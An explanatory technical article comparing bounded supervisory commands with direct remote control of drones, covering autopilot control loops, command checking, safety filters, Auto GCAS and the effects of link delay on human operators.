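# Human-on-the-loop supervision of semi-autonomous drones: bounded commands compared with direct remote control

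## Two ways to control a drone from a distance

A drone, or unmanned aircraft, flies with nobody on board. Its operator works from a ground control station, which ranges from a handheld box with two sticks to a trailer full of screens. A radio, cellular or satellite control link carries commands to the aircraft and returns video and instrument readings. In direct remote control, also called teleoperation, the operator steers continuously, usually with the sticks. In supervisory control, the operator gives occasional commands, such as "hold", "climb to 100 metres" or "land", and an onboard computer flies the aircraft. Engineers have argued since the 1960s that supervisory control has safety advantages when the operator is far away. A proposed US rule, Part 108, would remove the option of hand-flying from many flights beyond the operator's sight, and its final text was still under federal review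 in early December, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

Suppose a four-rotor drone is inspecting a row of roofs at 10 metres per second when a crane swings its jib across the flight path, 60 metres ahead. At that speed the drone will reach the jib in six seconds.

An operator with sticks sees the jib on the video and pulls back. The sticks set this drone's tilt and thrust, so it leans backwards and begins to slow. Leaning leaves less of the thrust to hold the drone up, so the operator adds throttle to stop it sinking. As the speed nears zero, the operator has to level the drone at the right moment, because it will keep creeping towards the crane if levelled too early and start moving backwards if levelled too late. Wind then pushes the drone about for as long as it hovers. Throughout the manoeuvre, the operator has to see what each correction did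 before judging the next.

An operator with a "hold" button sees the same jib and presses the button. If the drone runs PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, it then stops and hovers at a fixed position and altitude without further input, as PX4's *Hold Mode (Multicopter)* describes. It needs a position fix to do this, usually from GPS. The operator also has less control over how the drone stops. If the drone is below a preset minimum altitude when the command arrives, it first climbs to that altitude, which is sensible over an open field but could be a problem under a crane.

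Both operators had to notice the crane's jib and decide to stop. The hold command replaced the series of corrections that an operator would otherwise make after that decision, but it did not detect the crane.

### Who closes which loop

Those corrections belong to nested feedback loops. A feedback loop measures something, compares it with the desired value, makes a correction and measures again. Whoever or whatever makes the correction "closes" the loop. The innermost loop on a drone controls thrust and attitude (which way the aircraft tilts and points). The next loop controls the flight path, meaning speed, direction and height. Outside that is navigation, the choice of route. The outermost loop is the mission, which covers the purpose of the flight and whether to continue it.

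PX4's *Controller Diagrams* set out the inner part of this chain for a multicopter. A position controller takes the gap between where the aircraft is and where it should be, and turns the gap into a commanded velocity:

commanded velocity = K × (target position − measured position), cut off at a maximum

With K at 1 per second and a maximum of 12 metres per second, if the wind has carried the drone 2 metres from its hover point, the controller commands 2 metres per second back towards it. At 50 metres, it commands the maximum of 12. A velocity controller compares the commanded velocity with the measured one and produces an acceleration, which the software converts into a tilt and a thrust. An attitude controller turns any error in the tilt into a rate of rotation, and a rate controller turns that rate into motor commands.

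The autopilot imposes limits along most of this chain, and a designer can use a limit to set a priority. For example, the software calculates the vertical thrust first and caps it at the maximum, T_max. The horizontal thrust then cannot exceed √(T_max² − T_vertical²), so a drone that lacks the thrust for both drifts sideways before it loses height.

Flight modes differ in where the operator's input enters this chain. In the crane example, the operator used the sticks to set tilt and thrust, so the computer closed only the attitude loop. The operator closed the flight-path loop by eye and also handled navigation and the mission. After the button press, the computer closed both loops, and the operator still decided whether and how to continue the inspection.

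*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) describes a coarser version of this model, proposed earlier by the human-factors researcher Missy Cummings and her colleagues. Their model has three loops: flight control, navigation, and mission and payload management. The operator also monitors the health of the aircraft's systems, which cuts across all three. In their model, flight control is the most critical loop, and a person who works inside it has to give it a lot of attention.

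### The ladder of control levels

*An Assessment of Pilot Control Interfaces for Unmanned Aircraft* (Williams, 2007) is fairly old, but it is the most careful inventory of where operators enter the control chain. Kevin Williams, a researcher at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), examined the controls of 15 unmanned aircraft systems, most of them military, from nine manufacturers. He visited the manufacturers in person because few would describe their interfaces to outsiders, and he sorted the controls into four levels.

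| What the operator commands | Sideways | Up and down | What the computer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control surfaces | Ailerons, which set roll acceleration | Surfaces that set pitch acceleration | Nothing |
| Bank or vertical speed | Bank angle or turn rate | Vertical speed | Reaches the commanded value and keeps it within limits |
| Heading or altitude | Compass heading | Altitude | Also turns or climbs, and levels off on time |
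| Waypoint | A point on the map | Altitude for that point | Also flies the path to the point |

Speed has a shorter ladder of its own, from thrust, through airspeed, to a time or airspeed for each waypoint.

The lower the level of command, the more the operator has to work out how the aircraft's motion will build up over time. Moving the ailerons sets a roll acceleration, which builds up into a roll rate and then a bank angle. The bank angle produces a rate of turn, which changes the heading, and flying that heading changes the aircraft's position. An aeroplane flying at 50 metres per second and banked at 30 degrees turns by about 6.5 degrees a second. To turn through 90 degrees, an operator who commands bank has to watch for about 14 seconds and level the wings at the right moment, while an operator who commands heading only has to type in the new one.

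Even these early systems made little use of the bottom level. Only two of the 15, the Hunter and the Pioneer, let anyone move the control surfaces directly. The person who did so was an "external pilot", who kept the aircraft in plain sight, used a radio box like a hobbyist's, and flew only the takeoff and the landing. Both programmes already planned to automate those too. All 15 systems offered waypoints. The Predator had a joystick and a forward camera view, and might pass for an aircraft that its crew flew entirely by hand, but moving that joystick sideways commanded a bank angle and moving it forward or back commanded a rate of climb. (With one autopilot mode switched on, the same forward push commanded airspeed instead, an obvious invitation to error.)

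In Williams's sample, nobody moved the control surfaces of an aircraft they could see only through a camera, so the history of drones does not run simply from hand-flown to automated.

Williams expected operators to sometimes need more direct control than waypoints. Moving waypoints on a map could be too slow if air traffic control wants a quick change of heading or another aircraft appears. An altitude command spares the operator from flying the aircraft to that altitude, but gives no choice of climb rate. Williams saw no need for more direct control than commands for bank angle and vertical speed, since these aircraft do not perform aerobatics.

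He also distinguished automation from autonomy, which he defined as an aircraft's ability to form its own flight goals. None of the 15 had this ability; they followed a route that a person had entered, or left it when a person told them to. A drone that obeys "hold" is semi-autonomous in a similarly limited sense, because a person decides that it should stop and the drone works out how.

### In the loop, on the loop

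The idea of supervisory control comes largely from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, and its early applications were under water and in space. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, including "semiautonomous systems" under human supervision. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, a later chapter on space robots, Sheridan compared the arrangement to a human supervisor with a human subordinate. The supervisor gives the machine goals, constraints, plans and orders. The machine uses these instructions and its own sensors and computing to carry out the task, and reports back.

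The supervisor still has plenty to do. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, lists Sheridan's five supervisory roles as planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. The roof inspector planned a route, loaded it into the drone, watched the video, pressed "hold" when the jib appeared, and will presumably route the next flight around the crane.

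In newer terminology, a human is *in* the loop if the system cannot proceed without the person's input, and *on* the loop if the system proceeds by itself while the person watches and can intervene. Levels 5 and 6 of a ten-level scale of automation that Chen and colleagues reproduce show the difference. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion only after the person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. If the operator has left the room, nothing happens at level 5, but the action goes ahead at level 6.

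A human is in the loop when flying a drone by hand, and also when approving every move a system makes, although the two feel very different to the operator. An FAA advisory committee defined the terms slightly differently. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, the committee's risk matrix uses "human in the loop" for manual systems and "human on the loop" for more automated ones, whose pilots remain responsible for the flight and must monitor it directly.

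Human-on-the-loop supervision does not prevent a collision if the operator isn't watching. If the roof inspector is checking a phone when the crane's jib swings across the drone's programmed route, the drone will keep following the route and hit the crane, just as a hand-flown drone might drift into it if its pilot stopped paying attention.

Writers also disagree about which term is broader. Sheridan treats supervisory control of a remote machine as a form of teleoperation. Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who is now a robotics professor at George Mason University, instead counts teleoperation as a form of supervisory control in a 2026 *IEEE Spectrum* article. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) summarised that article's lessons from military drones for driverless cars. Under either classification, the practical difference is whether a person or a computer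 keeps the aircraft on course between commands.

### The claim

The argument that supervision is safer depends on what engineers call a bounded command, which is a discrete instruction from a limited set, with limits on its values. The drone checks each command before carrying it out. The argument holds that, on the same flights and over the same link, an operator who gives bounded commands and leaves the drone's own control loops to execute them will have fewer and less serious accidents than one who steers it continuously by hand.

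According to Sheridan, the finding that supervisory control offered a way around communication delay dates to 1967. Supervisory control also helped when there was no delay but avoiding a collision required a faster reaction than a distant human could manage.

The claim is that commands are discrete instead of continuous and limited instead of unlimited, but either can be true without the other. "Hold" is both discrete and limited. An instruction to fly to any coordinates at any height, with no check for a hill in between, is discrete but has hardly any limits. Stick control is continuous but can also be limited. *Loiter Mode*, a documentation page for ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, describes a mode in which the operator flies with sticks but cannot by default exceed 5 metres per second horizontally. ArduPilot's *PosHold Mode* describes a cap on the lean angle, set to 45 degrees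 by default.

Discrete commands and limits protect against different things. A discrete command spares the operator from making repeated corrections over the link, while a limit stops a single bad input from putting the aircraft somewhere unsafe. If limits turned out to provide most of the safety benefit, a drone with well-limited control sticks might be nearly as safe as one with buttons, and the case for removing the sticks would be much weaker.

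Many consumer drones already stabilise themselves and limit what the operator can command with the sticks, so pure hand-flying is one end of a range. ArduPilot's *Flight Modes* grades control from full manual, through manual with limits or assistance and stabilised with limits, to automatic. Modes along this range differ in what the aircraft does when the operator lets go of the sticks. According to PX4's *Flight Modes (Multicopter)*, letting go in Acro mode stops the aircraft rotating but does nothing else to steady it. In Stabilized mode the aircraft levels itself but keeps moving, and the wind can shift it up, down or sideways. Altitude mode also holds a steady height. In Position mode the aircraft levels, brakes to a stop and holds its position against the wind.

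An operator in Position mode who sees the crane and lets go of the sticks therefore gets almost exactly the same result as one who presses the hold button. The sticks can also end a hold. By default, a PX4 multicopter in Hold returns control to the pilot when a stick moves through half its travel in about half a second. A comparison between "manual" and "supervised" drones means little unless the reader knows which manual mode the operators used, because the hold button replaces nearly all of the flying in Acro but only the release of a stick in Position mode.

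## How a bounded command is checked and carried out

Pressing a hold button and releasing a control stick can both leave a drone hovering, so the case for bounded commands rests largely on the checks the aircraft makes before and while carrying them out. Suppose the roof inspector's drone has stopped short of the crane, 30 metres above the ground, and the operator chooses "climb to 100 metres" so that it can pass over the jib.

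### From the button to the motors

The control station applies the first limits. It offers a short menu of commands, and its altitude box might accept only values from 10 to 120, so an operator who types 1,000 gets an error message and the drone receives nothing. The station then packs the command into a message. Many drones, including those running PX4 or ArduPilot, use a message format called MAVLink. In MAVLink's *Command Protocol*, a command consists of an identifying number and up to seven parameters, such as latitude, longitude and altitude.

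An altitude is ambiguous unless the message also gives the level it is measured from. If the roofs stand on ground 80 metres above sea level, a drone that measures from the ground will climb 70 metres, while one that measures from sea level will descend 10. One of MAVLink's two command messages has a field for this frame of reference. In the other, the frame depends on the receiving software. An autopilot that does not support the stated frame should reject the command, and substituting a different frame is an error under MAVLink.

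Commands can also be out of date when they arrive, so a careful design adds a time stamp and an expiry time. In *SRPT vs Smith Predictor for Vehicle Teleoperation*, Prakash, Vignati and Sabbioni (2023) describe how a remotely driven car could use the time stamp. If the operator sends a target relative to the car's last reported position, the car works out how far it has travelled since that report and adjusts for it. Their simulations avoided this calculation by sending the target in fixed map coordinates. As an example of expiry, the command list in ROS, an open-source toolkit for robot software, lets an outside authority approve a request to arm the motors, and the approval lasts for a stated number of seconds. MAVLink's description of ordinary commands includes no expiry time. According to a developers' discussion, *Question about handling command ACK ambiguity*, an autopilot may reject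 a command whose sequence number is older than that of the last one it received.

When a command arrives, the drone sends back an acknowledgement. If the station receives none, it repeats the command up to a set number of times before giving up. The drone may get the same command twice if only the acknowledgement was lost. For a drone that starts at 30 metres, repeating "climb to 100 metres" does no harm, but repeating "climb by 70 metres" would take it to 170. The developers' discussion describes MAVLink's commands as harmless to repeat.

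PX4's *VehicleCommandAck (UORB message)* lists six possible results in an acknowledgement: accepted, temporarily rejected, denied, unsupported, failed and in progress. A refusal can include a more specific reason. PX4's list explains "accepted" as accepted and executed, but under the MAVLink protocol it means only that the command is valid and that the autopilot will try to carry it out. An operator who sees "accepted" therefore still has to watch the altitude to find out whether the drone has cleared the crane.

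To carry out the climb, the autopilot sets its target altitude to 100 metres, and its position, velocity and attitude control loops fly the drone there. If the software treats the climb as a long-running command, the drone reports its progress as a percentage and the operator can send a cancellation. If a second copy of the command arrives during the climb, the drone should reply "temporarily rejected", which means it is busy.

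### Which commands are admissible

Most of the refusals that MAVLink defines mean that the autopilot cannot interpret a command, does not support it or cannot start it at that moment. The protocol leaves it to the autopilot to check whether the resulting flight would be safe, so an autopilot may return "accepted" after checking very little.

A stricter check starts with a safe set, which is all the states in which the drone breaks none of its limits. A state includes the drone's position, speed, tilt and battery charge. For each limit, the designer defines a margin, h, that is positive inside the limit and zero at its edge.

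| Limit | Margin h |
|---|---|
| Flight envelope | Highest safe speed − current speed |
| Geofence (a boundary drawn on the map) | Distance to the fence |
| Terrain | Height above the ground − minimum clearance |
| Traffic | Distance to the nearest aircraft − minimum separation |
| Battery | Charge left − charge needed to reach a landing place |

The drone is in the safe set if the smallest of these margins is zero or more. A drone in the safe set can still be unsafe. For example, one that is 5 metres inside the fence and flying towards it at 15 metres per second is about to leave the set. A command is therefore admissible only if its predicted path stays inside the safe set and ends in a state from which a fallback manoeuvre is still possible.

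The drone can test the second condition by simulating the fallback. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, compute the following quantity from the aircraft's state x:

h_I(x) = the smaller of (the lowest h along the fallback path) and (h_b at the end of that path)

Here h_b is the margin for a small backup set, in which the aircraft can remain indefinitely. For a quadcopter, this set could consist of states where it is nearly stationary inside the fence. If h_I is zero or more, the fallback works from where the aircraft is now, while a negative value means the fallback would break a limit on the way or fail to finish in time.

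Suppose the drone checks a command to climb to 100 metres. The map shows clear air above it, the ceiling is 120 metres, and a hover at 100 metres is an acceptable place to end. But the climb would leave 18 per cent of the battery, and landing from that height needs 20. The drone should refuse and give the battery as its reason, even though it could complete the climb safely.

Filters in recent research have the same two parts. *FastBridge* (2026) describes one for fast quadrotor flight. The filter predicts the drone's margin from every obstacle at a series of future instants, restricts the motor commands so that the margins stay positive, and applies a separate margin to the final instant. It also keeps each motor within its thrust limits and has a certified backup controller.

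### Stopping before the fence

For a geofence, the simplest fallback is to brake to a hover, and the calculation takes one line. A drone flying at speed v, which needs a time t to process its position and react and can then slow at a rate a, travels

stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a)

A drone flying towards the fence at 15 metres per second travels 7.5 metres during half a second of processing and another 37.5 metres while braking at 3 metres per second squared. The boundary check must therefore act at least 45 metres inside the fence. At 40 metres, the drone is still in the safe set because h is 40, but the simulated fallback would end 5 metres beyond the fence, so h_I is −5.

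The braking term grows with the square of the speed, so at 7.5 metres per second the drone needs only about 13 metres to stop. If a tailwind cuts the braking to 2.5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance rises from 45 metres to 52.5. Any error in the drone's measured position must be added to these distances.

A more agile drone can start braking much closer to an obstacle. Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, had a pilot fly a racing drone straight at a virtual wall at 104 kilometres per hour. The drone began to brake 15 metres from the wall and stopped 1.7 metres short of it, tilting to nearly 90 degrees as it braked. Those figures imply average braking of about 31 metres per second squared, roughly ten times the rate in the example above. A drone with the gentler braking of that example would have needed 139 metres to stop,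 not counting the distance flown during processing, so a designer cannot copy a safety margin from one drone to another.

### Checking throughout the flight

A check made before the climb depends on a prediction of the drone's path. A gust or a weak motor can push the drone off that path, and the flight software may contain faults. Run-time assurance therefore repeats the check throughout the flight. A small monitor compares the drone's state with the safe set many times a second. As long as the fallback remains possible, the monitor passes the main controller's output to the motors. When the margin runs out, it substitutes the output of a simple backup controller. Engineers call this layout the simplex architecture, and the standards body ASTM International sets out a version for aircraft in F3269.

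This design spares engineers from having to prove the main controller correct, which may be impossible if it is very complex or uses machine learning. They still need to verify the monitor, the backup controller and the switch between the two controllers. The resulting guarantee covers only safety, so a drone with a bad main controller might still fail to inspect any roofs.

Outright switching is crude, though. The aircraft flies normally until the last moment and then abandons its task for the backup manoeuvre. A control barrier function allows a more gradual intervention. It limits how quickly the margin may shrink, and the limit tightens as the margin gets smaller:

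rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

The designer chooses α, which must increase with h and be zero when h is zero. At the edge of the safe set, the inequality does not let the margin shrink, so a drone that obeys it never crosses the edge. In the usual design, a filter takes the input that the operator or main controller asked for and finds the closest input that satisfies the inequality. If the requested input already satisfies it, the filter leaves that input unchanged.

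If α(h) = 0.2 × h, where h is the distance to the fence in metres, the drone may approach at up to 15 metres per second when it is 75 metres away, 5 at 25 metres, and 1 at 5 metres. At 25 metres, a request for 3 metres per second passes unchanged and a request for 12 is reduced to 5. A drone that starts at 15 metres per second never has to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared to follow this rule, but it must start to slow at 75 metres, twice as far out as its brakes alone require. Doubling the 0.2 to 0.4 would let it start slowing at 37.5 metres, but it would then have to brake at 6 metres per second squared, which it cannot do.

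The example also assumes that the drone can set its speed directly. In practice, the controller commands acceleration, which appears in the second derivative of distance but not the first. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) therefore uses a "high-order" barrier function, which applies a second inequality of the same kind to a combination of distance and approach speed.

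A filter that works directly on the rotors' turning forces, or torques, has to account for a longer chain of effects, because torque changes the rotation rate, which changes the tilt, then the velocity and finally the position. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports three real flights with a filter of this type. The drone was commanded to fly in a straight line among nine cylinders that stood in for trees and barrels, and the filter, running 250 times a second, pushed it sideways around those in its way. The flights took place inside a net, where a motion-capture system measured the drone's position 240 times a second and the cylinders' positions were known in advance. They show that a small onboard computer can run the calculations fast enough, but a drone over a building site would have much worse information about its own position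 and the obstacles around it.

### The same filter over the sticks

The input to a barrier function need not come from a menu. In the racing-drone tests, the pilot flew by stick and wore video goggles. The pilot's commands for throttle and rotation rates went to a microcontroller weighing about 10 grams, which altered them where necessary and sent them to an ordinary flight controller. Each round of processing took about 350 microseconds. This arrangement, in which a person and a computer both shape the input, is called shared control.

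Both of Singletary's teams used blending, a simpler method than searching for the closest safe input. The filter mixes the pilot's command with the backup controller's:

output = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight λ depends on how much margin the fallback has left. In the F-16 version, λ is e^(−β × h_I), where β is a tuning constant, and it stays at 1 once the margin is gone. If β were 0.1 per metre, the backup would have a weight of about 1 per cent with 45 metres to spare, 37 per cent with 10 metres, and 100 per cent with none, so the pilot would hardly notice it far from the fence.

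In another racing-drone test, the pilot stopped sending commands at a height of 70 metres to imitate a radio failure. The drone fell, reached 60 kilometres per hour, and stopped 1.8 metres above the ground. In all the flights the team reported, the pilot kept at least some influence over the drone.

The 2026 work tested the filter on a much larger aircraft, the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software. Over five flights in September 2024, a pilot on board flew 14 test scenarios and deliberately tried to break the limits. In one, Singletary and colleagues set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them while the pilot tried to cross each in turn. In another, the pilot rolled aggressively towards a geofence for about 25 seconds, and the filter held the aircraft parallel to it. The backup had almost complete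 control during that time, so the pilot and the backup were barely sharing control.

The filter made the aircraft bob up and down when the pilot kept pressing against the altitude floor, because the weight λ rose and fell with the margin. A stronger backup would have damped the motion, but the team decided against it because it would have left the pilot with less authority. The filter also began to intervene well above the floor. The racing-drone team had already found that a blended filter makes the drone sluggish in every direction close to a boundary, including along the boundary, where moving would be safe.

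Breaking Defense's *DARPA, Army Test Optionally Manned Helicopter (It’s Not A.I.)* describes an experimental Sikorsky helicopter that its crew could control in two ways. They could tap instructions such as "take off" or "land around there" on a tablet, or move a joystick-like control whose input the computer turned into precise adjustments. The computer monitored the flight even under full manual control and could take over if a crash was imminent. A non-pilot with 45 minutes of training operated the helicopter for almost an hour, with test pilots aboard for safety. The company's account does not compare accidents or errors between the tablet and the joystick.

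These tests weaken one argument for removing the sticks, because a filter can prevent an operator from flying through a fence or into the ground while leaving the sticks in place. The operator must still send a stream of corrections across the link. The racing pilot's video was delayed by only 25 milliseconds and the VISTA pilot sat in the aircraft, so neither set of tests shows how well a person steers through a filter from far away.

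### A fielded example

The longest operational record for a system of this kind comes from crewed fighters. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, the flight computer takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g. It is close to a pure simplex design in which the pilot takes the place of the untrusted controller and there is only one backup manoeuvre.

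The F-16 needed an automatic ground collision avoidance system because pilots were flying undamaged aircraft into the ground, often after they had blacked out under high g-forces or lost track of which way was up. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98 per cent of these deaths and credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 saves and 13 pilots. One of the pilots saved was a trainee from an allied air force who had passed out in flight (Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*).

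Those counts come from the system's developers, and each save involves a judgement about what would otherwise have happened, though that judgement is not hard when the pilot is unconscious and the aircraft is diving. Other forces evidently find the record persuasive. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported on 2 December that Israel will soon fit it to its F-16s.

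Much of the design effort went into preventing unnecessary activations. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. The Air Force Research Laboratory says it starts its recovery "at the last instant". This lets pilots fly low and maneuver hard without interruption, which the more cautious VISTA filter did not fully allow near its floor.

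The record supports only part of the case for bounded commands. It is good evidence that an automatic limit can save an aircraft that its pilot would otherwise have lost. But the pilots all flew with a stick, so the record doesn't show whether discrete commands are safer than continuous ones.

### Where bounds fail

A limit protects the drone only from hazards in the data it uses. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, and neither includes a crane that went up last week. If the crane's jib is directly above the roof inspector's drone and the map shows clear air, "climb to 100 metres" passes every check and the drone hits the jib. Sensors on the aircraft can detect some of the hazards missing from the data. Sikorsky's helicopter used cameras and a laser scanner to detect wires, towers and moving vehicles. The racing drone had to stay inside a hand-drawn box, and its designers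 left building the safe set from what its sensors detected to future work.

The choice of limits can also leave gaps. During some of the VISTA tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly because the filter did not limit the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. The filter capped commanded g-force at 4 g, but the measured g-force briefly exceeded that cap by a fraction of a g. The filter's designers had used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds to a command, and the real response overshot. They suggest a wider margin or a better model.

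Faulty sensors are more dangerous, because one failure can disable the monitor and mislead the pilot at the same time. On 6 May 2023, an F-16 took off from Osan Air Base in South Korea and entered cloud. About 11 seconds after takeoff, it lost part of its electrical power, and with it the valid data from its navigation unit, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*. The main horizon display was wrong, but it kept moving and gave no warning. The pilot saw that it disagreed with the standby instrument and became disoriented. He ejected about 700 feet above the ground, and the $29 million aircraft was destroyed when it crashed in a field.

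Auto GCAS is designed to prevent this kind of accident, but it needed the same navigation data and had reported a failure and gone offline. A second system, which returns the aircraft to level flight when the pilot presses a button, had done the same, although this pilot did not try it. Shutting down was probably the right response, since an automatic pull-up towards a false horizon might have been worse, but an independent source of attitude data for the monitor would have been better still. Small drones often have only one GPS receiver, and if it gives a wrong position, a geofence check that relies on it will steer the drone as if that position were correct.

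The hardest cases are those in which a limit works as intended but should not be enforced. The inspection drone might be at 118 metres, just under its 120-metre ceiling, when a helicopter appears at the same height and the only clear way out is up. A filter that treats the ceiling as absolute will block the climb. The designer can rank the limits in advance so that a collision warning overrides the ceiling, much as PX4 prioritises height over sideways thrust. This works for conflicts the designer anticipated, provided that the drone detects the helicopter. Ranking the limits will not catch a mistaken command that is safe to fly.

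An override lets the pilot handle conflicts that nobody foresaw. The VISTA pilot could override the filter, and ended one of the tests by doing so. But an override also removes the protection from a pilot who has misread the situation, like the one in cloud over Osan who could not tell which way was up.

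## What delay does to each kind of control

The pilots who tested the racing drone and the VISTA faced almost no delay. The roof inspector may be watching a picture that is a third of a second old, and each command takes additional time to reach the drone and take effect. Engineers first turned to supervisory control because of delays like these.

### Where the time goes

Several small delays add up between an event at the drone and the drone's response to the operator's command. The following delay budget is invented but plausible for a drone on a cellular link.

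| Stage | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| The camera exposes and reads out a frame | 30 |
| The drone compresses the video | 80 |
| The network carries it to the operator | 200 |
| The control station decodes and displays it | 60 |
| The operator notices and reacts | 300 |
| The network carries the command back | 80 |
| The autopilot and motors respond | 50 |

The total delay is 0.8 seconds, including 0.5 seconds from the link and the equipment. The picture on the screen is 370 milliseconds old, so a drone flying at 15 metres per second is about 5.5 metres ahead of where it appears. In her *IEEE Spectrum* article, Cummings puts the human response at 200 to 500 milliseconds, and improving the network will not shorten it.

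Measured delays vary a lot. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports typical delays of 180 to 550 milliseconds, depending on interference and terrain, in tests of a long-range radio video link in an industrial district. Prakash and colleagues timed 5,000 video frames and driving commands over a 4G connection in a city. Their later simulations used delays of 169 to 300 milliseconds for video and a constant 60 milliseconds for commands, whose delays had varied less.

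Self-driving car companies, whose remote staff advise cars that get stuck, have published more recent figures. Seven of them answered questions for the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), and those that disclosed a typical one-way delay put it at about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Motional's video took 300 milliseconds to reach its staff, while messages in the other direction took 80. Two companies reported worst cases of 333 and 500 milliseconds, and Tesla and Aurora gave no figures. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives medians of 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad. These are all one-way delays, so a full exchange takes the delay in both directions plus the time the person needs to think.

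Satellite links are slower still. Their delay can be two seconds or more, according to *Long Distance Teleoperation*, a project page from NREC, a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

### Why late corrections make a drone swing

In the 1960s, the American engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues studied how pilots correct errors and found that people adapt to the vehicle they are controlling. They anticipate more when it responds sluggishly and use a lighter touch when it responds sharply. The person and the vehicle together therefore behave in much the same way across many vehicles. After a delay, they reduce the error at a rate proportional to its size. McRuer's crossover model describes this behaviour with two numbers, the delay and the crossover frequency, ω, which measures how quickly the person corrects. If ω is 1 radian per second, a drone 2 metres off course moves back at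 2 metres per second.

Brisk correction keeps errors small, but it is risky if the corrections arrive late. Suppose the drone is swaying from side to side. A correction meant for the leftward part of the sway may arrive when the drone is already moving right, and push it further right. The phase margin measures how far the system is from this condition:

phase margin (in radians) = π/2 − ω × (human delay + link delay)

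At a margin of zero, the corrections keep the sway going indefinitely. Below zero, they make it grow. Engineers often ask for a margin of 45 degrees, or π/4 radians, which gives an upper limit on how briskly the operator can correct:

highest usable ω = (π/4) ÷ (human delay + link delay)

The next table applies this formula with a human delay of 0.2 seconds, the low end of Cummings's range. The last two columns show the limit's effect in wind, calculated with the same model.

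| Link delay | Highest usable ω (radians per second) | Fastest wind cycle the operator can reduce | Furthest drift when a gust starts pushing at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | One every 2 seconds | 0.7 m |
| 0.2 s | 2.0 | One every 4 seconds | 1.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.1 | One every 7 seconds | 2.3 m |
| 2 s | 0.36 | One every 21 seconds | 7.2 m |

With no link delay, the operator can stop the drone within a metre of where it was when the gust hit. With a two-second delay, the drone drifts more than seven metres and could easily hit the next building. If the wind rises and falls faster than the limit in the third column, the operator's corrections do not help and may even make the drone's movements larger.

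If an operator kept correcting at 3.9 radians per second, as if the drone were close by, the phase margin would reach zero at a link delay of only 0.2 seconds. At 0.5 seconds it would be about −68 degrees, and every correction would add to the swing.

The model describes someone correcting errors as they appear. People do better when they can see a bend coming and steer early, and worse when the vehicle is hard to fly, because their own delay then grows. The model's main prediction still matches what drivers do. Zhang and colleagues had people drive a simulated car by remote control, and a plotted run with an 800-millisecond delay shows the car overshooting for some time after each turn.

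An onboard autopilot avoids both the link delay and the human reaction time. If its total delay were 20 milliseconds, the same formula would allow corrections at 39 radians per second, although slow motors or sensors would usually reduce that limit. The autopilot also measures the unwanted velocity directly, so it can start to oppose a gust before the operator can see on the video that the drone has moved.

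PX4's Position mode also gives this advantage to an operator who uses sticks instead of buttons, because the drone corrects for gusts onboard and a delayed link does not affect the correction. In Stabilized mode, the operator has to correct for the wind over the link. The crossover model is therefore a strong argument against flying in Stabilized or Acro mode over a slow link, but a much weaker one against sticks in general. An operator in Position mode still has to steer between obstacles with delayed video, but can let go of the sticks at any time and wait for the video to catch up.

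### Moving and waiting

Operators found that way of coping on their own in the experiments that led to supervisory control. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, and in the early 1960s nobody knew whether a person could do useful work with such a delay. Sheridan and his doctoral student William Ferrell asked volunteers to grasp a small block with a remote mechanical hand that could move in two directions. The volunteers could see the hand clearly, but it followed their movements with a delay of 0, 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds.

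The volunteers managed the task by making a move, stopping to see where the hand ended up, and then making another. Sheridan and Ferrell could predict how long a task would take from the number of these corrective moves:

completion time ≈ time without delay + number of corrective moves × (delay + reaction time)

They set the reaction time at 0.2 seconds. A task that took 5 seconds without delay and needed four corrective moves would therefore take about 18.6 seconds at the longest delay. Ferrell studied the subject further in his doctoral thesis, *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1964).

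Later experiments with an arm that could move and turn in every direction showed the same straight-line relationship. Delay added the most time to the final positioning, which needed the greatest precision. In a NASA simulation, operators switched from continuous control to moving and waiting once the delay reached a quarter of a second. They took longer as the delay grew but lined things up just as accurately.

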